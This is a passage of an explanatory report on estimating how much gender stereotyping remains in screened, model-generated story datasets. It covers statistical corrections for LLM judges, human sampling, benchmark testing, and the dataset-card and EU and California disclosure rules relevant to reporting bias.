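Using old error rates can also reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade the biology answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades put it 13 points behind because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. When Fiedler corrected the grades with the same error rates for both models, Gemma fell 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A developer who measures a judge's error rates on uncleaned stories and applies them to cleaned ones risks the same kind of mistake.

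The correction magnifies such mistakes because it divides by the difference between the recall and the false-positive rate. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes 1.3 points when the difference is 0.75 and 5 points when it is 0.2.

### Reading a random sample

People can estimate the remaining bias by reading a random sample of the stories that passed screening, without assuming anything about a judge's recall. If they read 500 stories and find 22 stereotyped ones, the estimate is 4.4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 6.6%. That interval is wide, but it excludes the 2.0% estimate from the judge with blind spots. Reading four times as many stories would roughly halve its width.

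If 1% of the stories contained a stereotype, a random sample of 300 would have none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A sample of 300 with no stereotypes therefore doesn't rule out a true share of about 1%, or 83 of the 8,280 remaining stories. If the developer replaces the discarded stories with new ones, the sample has to come from the refilled dataset.

The sample must be random. Stories flagged by another model are useful for finding examples, but they aren't enough to estimate the share of stereotyped stories. Drawing half the sample from stories about women and half from stories about men also makes sense, although the interval for each half is wider than for the full sample. If 11 of the 250 stories in one half were stereotyped, the interval for that half would be about 2.5% to 7.7%.

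A developer could instead use the 500 human labels to measure the new judge's error rates on the survivors, then apply the correction to all 8,280 stories. This solves the problem of blind spots, but it is less precise. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² × R(1 − R)/m₁ ] / (R − F)²

where f is the flagged share, p the corrected share, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The judge reads n stories, and the human labels include m₀ harmless stories and m₁ stereotyped ones. With 478 harmless stories and 22 stereotyped ones, and the same recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 5%, the 95% interval is about 1.6% to 7.1%. Simply counting the 22 stereotyped stories gave a narrower one.

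This result is typical when the bias is rare. Lee and colleagues show that a judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true share is near one half. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, and none gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier set of questions.

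Other studies have had the same problem. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which corrected a model's labels for 2,977 police incident logs, reported wide intervals for the rarer categories. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions. The interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so the study couldn't determine which was higher. A developer comparing a dataset before and after cleaning would need many more than 48 labels for each version.

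The best use of a judge is to refine the human count. In prediction-powered inference, the developer starts with the share that people found in the sample and adjusts it if the judge flags the sample more or less often than the whole dataset:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in dataset − judge's share in sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge agrees with people. For the judge with 80% recall, it is about 0.41. If that judge flags 9.0% of the sample but 8.3% of the whole dataset, the sample probably contains slightly too many stereotypes, and the estimate falls from 4.4% to 4.1%. The interval becomes about a sixth narrower. For the judge with only 40% recall, the weight is lower and the interval hardly changes, but the stereotypes it misses don't distort the estimate.

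*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method makes better use of the labels than the correction formula does. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the methods tested. It doesn't reliably correct for a bad judge, though, because most of its intervals in the biology test still missed the true difference.

### When the readers disagree

People may disagree about what counts as a stereotype, and a larger sample doesn't resolve that. Suppose three people read each of the 500 stories, and nine stories get flags from all three readers, 22 from at least two and 41 from at least one. The share of stereotyped stories is then 1.8%, 4.4% or 8.2%, depending on how many readers must flag a story for it to count. The developer should choose this threshold before anyone starts reading, and keep every reader's labels so that others can apply a different one.

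Readers also make mistakes. If they catch 90% of the stereotypes and wrongly flag 2% of the other stories, they will report a share of 5.8% when the true share is 4.3%. Most stories are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms noticeably raises the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that such mistakes carry over to the estimated error rates of any judge measured against the same labels. The judge's measured recall then shows how often it agrees with the readers, not how often it is right.

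The readers shouldn't know which stories have been cleaned, because they may expect those to be better. A developer can mix cleaned and uncleaned stories and hide which are which until the labels are complete. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar took a similar precaution by having an expert review their test sentences without knowing which set each one came from.

Raters often find it easier to compare texts than to decide whether each one is biased. Hada and colleagues showed raters four statements at a time and asked which was the most biased and which the least. These two choices settle five of the six comparisons between the four statements. When the researchers randomly split the answers into two halves and ranked the statements using each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86.

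That is good agreement, but the task was easier than judging cleaned stories because the statements varied widely in bias by design. All 20 raters also came from one research lab in India. A ranking also can't show what share of the stories is stereotyped until someone decides where in the ranking stereotyping begins. It is most useful for checking whether cleaned stories rank as less biased than uncleaned ones from the same prompts.

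### A test suite for the trained model

The developer should also compare the trained model with one trained on the uncleaned text. Pikuliak's GenderBench is a ready-made test that uses 60,469 prompts, in 14 groups called probes, to measure 19 kinds of harmful behaviour.

In some GenderBench probes, the model writes text, such as a reference letter for John or a profile of a character whose motto is "I am emotional". In others, it makes decisions, such as how to rank CVs with women's and men's names. In one, it decides who is right in a couple's argument about the laundry, then decides again with the roles reversed. GenderBench grades each result as healthy, cautionary, critical or catastrophic, and gives confidence intervals for nearly all of them.

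GenderBench measures bias with simple rules, such as counting pronouns or reading the answer to a multiple-choice question, instead of using a language model as a judge. The rules can miss subtle bias, but they don't share the blind spots of a screening model, so the suite is a good choice for the measure that isn't used in the cleaning.

The developer should compare the two trained models' scores rather than their grades, because a real improvement may be too small to change a grade. The prompts used to generate the training text also shouldn't copy the benchmark's probes. A model trained on thousands of balanced profiles of software developers will probably score well on a GenderBench probe for the same kind of profile, even if its bedtime stories are as biased as before.

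## What should a dataset's authors report about the remaining bias?

The authors should report how much bias of each kind the dataset had before and after cleaning, how they measured it, and what they discarded. Otherwise, calling the dataset "debiased" could mean that few of its stories contain stereotypes, or only that as many are about women as about men. Laws in the European Union and California require some developers to publish information about their training text, but not figures for gender bias.

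### What readers need

Most of the following fits on a dataset card, with the prompts and word lists in separate files:

1. The definition of each kind of bias, with an example, and the reference for each count, such as an even split or labour statistics.
2. The exact versions and settings of the generator and the screening model, the dates on which the authors used them, and every prompt in full, because small changes to a prompt can change the verdicts.
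3. The word lists, with a note of any list that the authors used both to rewrite the prompts and to measure the result.
4. The number of texts after each step, from the first generation to the released dataset.
5. The number of discarded texts about each gender, and the number of replacements.
6. Each measure of bias before and after cleaning, with its confidence interval, the number of texts behind it, and whether people or a model judged them.
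7. The direction of the remaining bias, which the DR score leaves out.
8. The genders and languages that the authors did not cover.
9. The uses that the authors advise against.

The authors should also consider publishing the discarded stories in a separate file. Readers could then check whether the screen removed stereotypes or mainly removed stories in which women face prejudice. Somebody could train a model on the discarded stories, so the authors should ask people how they plan to use them before giving access. Shieh and colleagues have this rule for their 500,000 generated texts, some of which contain stereotypes.

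### Why "60% of bias removed" isn't enough

If the developer writes only "60% of bias removed" on the card for the 10,000 stories, readers can't tell what the figure measures, because the same cleaning can produce very different percentages depending on what the developer counts. The table uses the version of the example in which the screen wrongly flagged more stories about women than about men.

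| What the developer counts | Before screening | After screening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped stories | 1,200 | 360 | 70% fewer |
| Stereotyped share of all stories | 12% | 4.3% | 64% lower |
| Stories that the screening model flags | 1,720 | 0 | 100% fewer |
| Distance of the women's share from an even split | 0 points | 2.7 points | Worse |

A drop in the number of stereotyped stories is poor evidence that a dataset has become less biased, because the number can fall simply because the dataset shrinks. If a developer deleted 60% of the stories at random, about 60% of the stereotyped ones would be deleted too, but the remaining stories would be about as biased as before.

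The developer also can't know the exact figures of 1,200 and 360 unless people read every story. Suppose readers find stereotypes in 60 of 500 stories sampled at random before screening and in 22 of 500 sampled after it. The share has fallen by 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%, so the "60%" on the card is a rounded estimate that could easily be off by 15 points or more.

A complete statement could look like this:

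> We generated 10,000 English stories with Model A, version 2.1, half about women and half about men, and screened them with Model B, version 4. Our prompts, settings and word lists are in the attached files. The screen discarded 1,080 stories about women and 640 about men, which we did not replace. Of the 8,280 stories in the released dataset, 47.3% are about women, slightly below our reference of an even split. We count a story as stereotyped if it ties a trait, role or behaviour to a gender. Three people read 500 random stories from before screening and 500 from after it, without knowing which were which. Half of each sample was about women. At least two readers found a stereotype in 12.0% of the unscreened stories (95% interval 9.4% to 15.1%) and 4.4% of the screened ones (2.9% to 6.6%), a reduction of 63% (41% to 77%). In the screened sample, 11 of the 250 stories about women and 11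 of the 250 about men were stereotyped. In 400 matched pairs where both stories passed the screen, the stories about men had three more agency words per 1,000 than those about women (one to five). The dataset has no stories about non-binary people. We have not tested other languages, or whether a model trained on these stories is less biased. We advise against using the stories to train systems that make decisions about real people.

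This is much longer than "60% of bias removed", but it takes up less than a page. Unlike the percentage, it shows that the screen made the numbers of women and men less equal and that the stories still describe women and men differently.

### What published datasets disclose

Three published examples each leave out something on the list, although only one of them comes from an attempt to remove bias.

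Shieh and colleagues created their dataset to study bias in language models, not to train them. They published it with a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset's creation and purpose. The datasheet lists the five generators and the collection dates, 16 August to 7 November 2023. Each entry contains the prompt, the generated text and the time of generation. It also contains the prompt given to the model that labelled the characters' names and genders, and that model's answer, so a reader can check any label.

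The datasheet includes details that a developer might be tempted to omit. For example, it discloses that 10,000 of the 100,000 texts from Claude 2.0 came from its website rather than its programming interface, and that some of Llama 2's answers were blank. Shieh and colleagues also estimate the error rates of their labels and acknowledge that their list of gendered words is incomplete.

But the datasheet leaves out the figures for gender bias, which are only in the accompanying paper. Its advice on use is also incomplete. Shieh and colleagues condemn any use of the dataset to harass or discriminate against real people, but they don't warn against using it to train a model that writes stories, which seems a more likely mistake.

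The second example is a set of one million profiles of invented school pupils, which Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated with the model Qwen2.5-72B in *HACHIMI*. Each profile describes a pupil's schoolwork, personality, friendships and mental health. Researchers can use the profiles to simulate pupils when testing educational software.

Jiang and colleagues set quotas for gender, and the dataset matched them almost exactly in a check of about 150,000 profiles. They explain that they use two gender categories to match existing surveys and don't mean to imply that gender is binary. They also caution against using the profiles for surveillance, automated profiling or decisions about real pupils.

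They report much less about bias. They removed or regenerated profiles that a filter flagged as toxic or offensive, but the main text doesn't say how many, in total or by gender. They acknowledge that the profiles may reflect the generator's biases and that they didn't examine fairness in depth. Readers therefore learn that the dataset has the intended number of girls, but not whether the profiles rely on stereotypes, such as describing girls as kind and boys as clever.

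A high correlation with real pupils' answers doesn't show that a dataset's gender differences are accurate. Jiang and colleagues had a language model answer survey questions as each invented pupil, then compared the average answers of 16 groups with those of real pupils. The groups combined four levels of achievement, two genders and two levels of psychological risk. For confidence in mathematics, the correlation was above 0.95 in all five world regions. But a correlation that high could come almost entirely from differences between strong and weak pupils, even if the differences between girls and boys were wrong.

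Görge and colleagues give the most information about cleaning, though they cleaned human-written text. They define both kinds of bias they try to reduce and explain why they count only two genders.

| | Shieh and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Görge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the text | Studying bias | Simulating pupils | Testing a cleaning method |
| Source of the text | Five named models | One named model | Human writers |
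| Genders counted | Female, male and non-binary | Female and male | Female and male |
| Amount removed | Nothing | Not in the main text | 13,452 sentences with strong stereotypes |
| Gender balance before and after cleaning | No cleaning to compare | Only the quotas and the result | Yes |
| Share of stereotyped texts before and after cleaning | No cleaning to compare | Not in the main text | No |

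The most useful dataset card would combine the first dataset's record-keeping, the second's warnings and the third's before-and-after scores. It would also need an estimate of how many stereotypes remain, which none of the three provides.

### Duties to examine bias and duties to publish it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They also have to take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

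*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes a requirement that the data also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. This doesn't necessarily mean an even split between women and men, so a developer still has to choose a reference and justify it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

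Once the duties apply, developers will have to document how they comply. The documentation is for national authorities and the organisations that assess products, and public bodies that enforce equality law will be able to request it. Developers won't have to publish what they found about bias.

The duties also fall on the developer of the high-risk system, not on someone who only publishes a dataset. A company that trains hiring software on someone else's generated biographies will have to examine them itself. This will be much easier if the dataset's authors have reported what they measured and discarded.

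The Digital Omnibus also allows developers of other AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union states that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The permission is unlikely to matter for stories about invented women and men, because the characters aren't real people and EU law doesn't list gender as sensitive data.

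A separate part of the AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content using an official form. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

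Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer must disclose whether it created synthetic data to train the model, and name any general-purpose models on the market that it used to generate that data. This part of the template excludes models that only clean data, so the developer doesn't have to name the screening model there.

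The form has no field for gender bias. The closest field covers other characteristics of the data, including demographic ones, and developers complete it only if the information is readily available and relevant. They can add more voluntarily. The European Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its training data and avoid discrimination, but a summary without figures for bias is of little use for that.

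Developers may describe downloaded datasets in even less detail. They must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. A set of 10,000 short stories would usually fall far below that threshold, so a general description would be enough.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who make generative AI systems available to people in the state to post documentation about their training data online. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the current wording, lists 12 items that the documentation must cover, including whether the developer used synthetic data and whether and why it cleaned or modified the data. A developer who screened stories to reduce gender bias therefore has to disclose the screening and its purpose, but does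 not have to report whether the screening worked.

| Rule | Must developers examine training data for bias? | Must they publish anything about bias? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU summary for general-purpose models | No | No | Since August 2025 for new models |
| California's transparency law | No | Only the purpose, if they cleaned the data to reduce bias | Since January 2026 |

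International standards don't yet fill the gap. Görge and colleagues use definitions from ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021, a technical report on bias in AI systems. The report defines bias broadly, as systematic differences in how people, groups or objects are treated, and data bias more narrowly, as properties of data that make AI systems "perform better or worse for different groups".

The narrower definition suits a system that recognises faces or sorts job applications, because developers can compare its accuracy for women and men. It is harder to apply to stories. A model that writes every engineer as a man may write equally well about both genders, so it isn't clear what "worse" would mean.

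Görge and colleagues found that existing standards and codes of practice lack concrete guidance on detecting and reducing bias in unstructured data such as text. Authors who report in a dataset card that they followed ISO guidance on bias therefore still have to state which definition, reference and measures they used.
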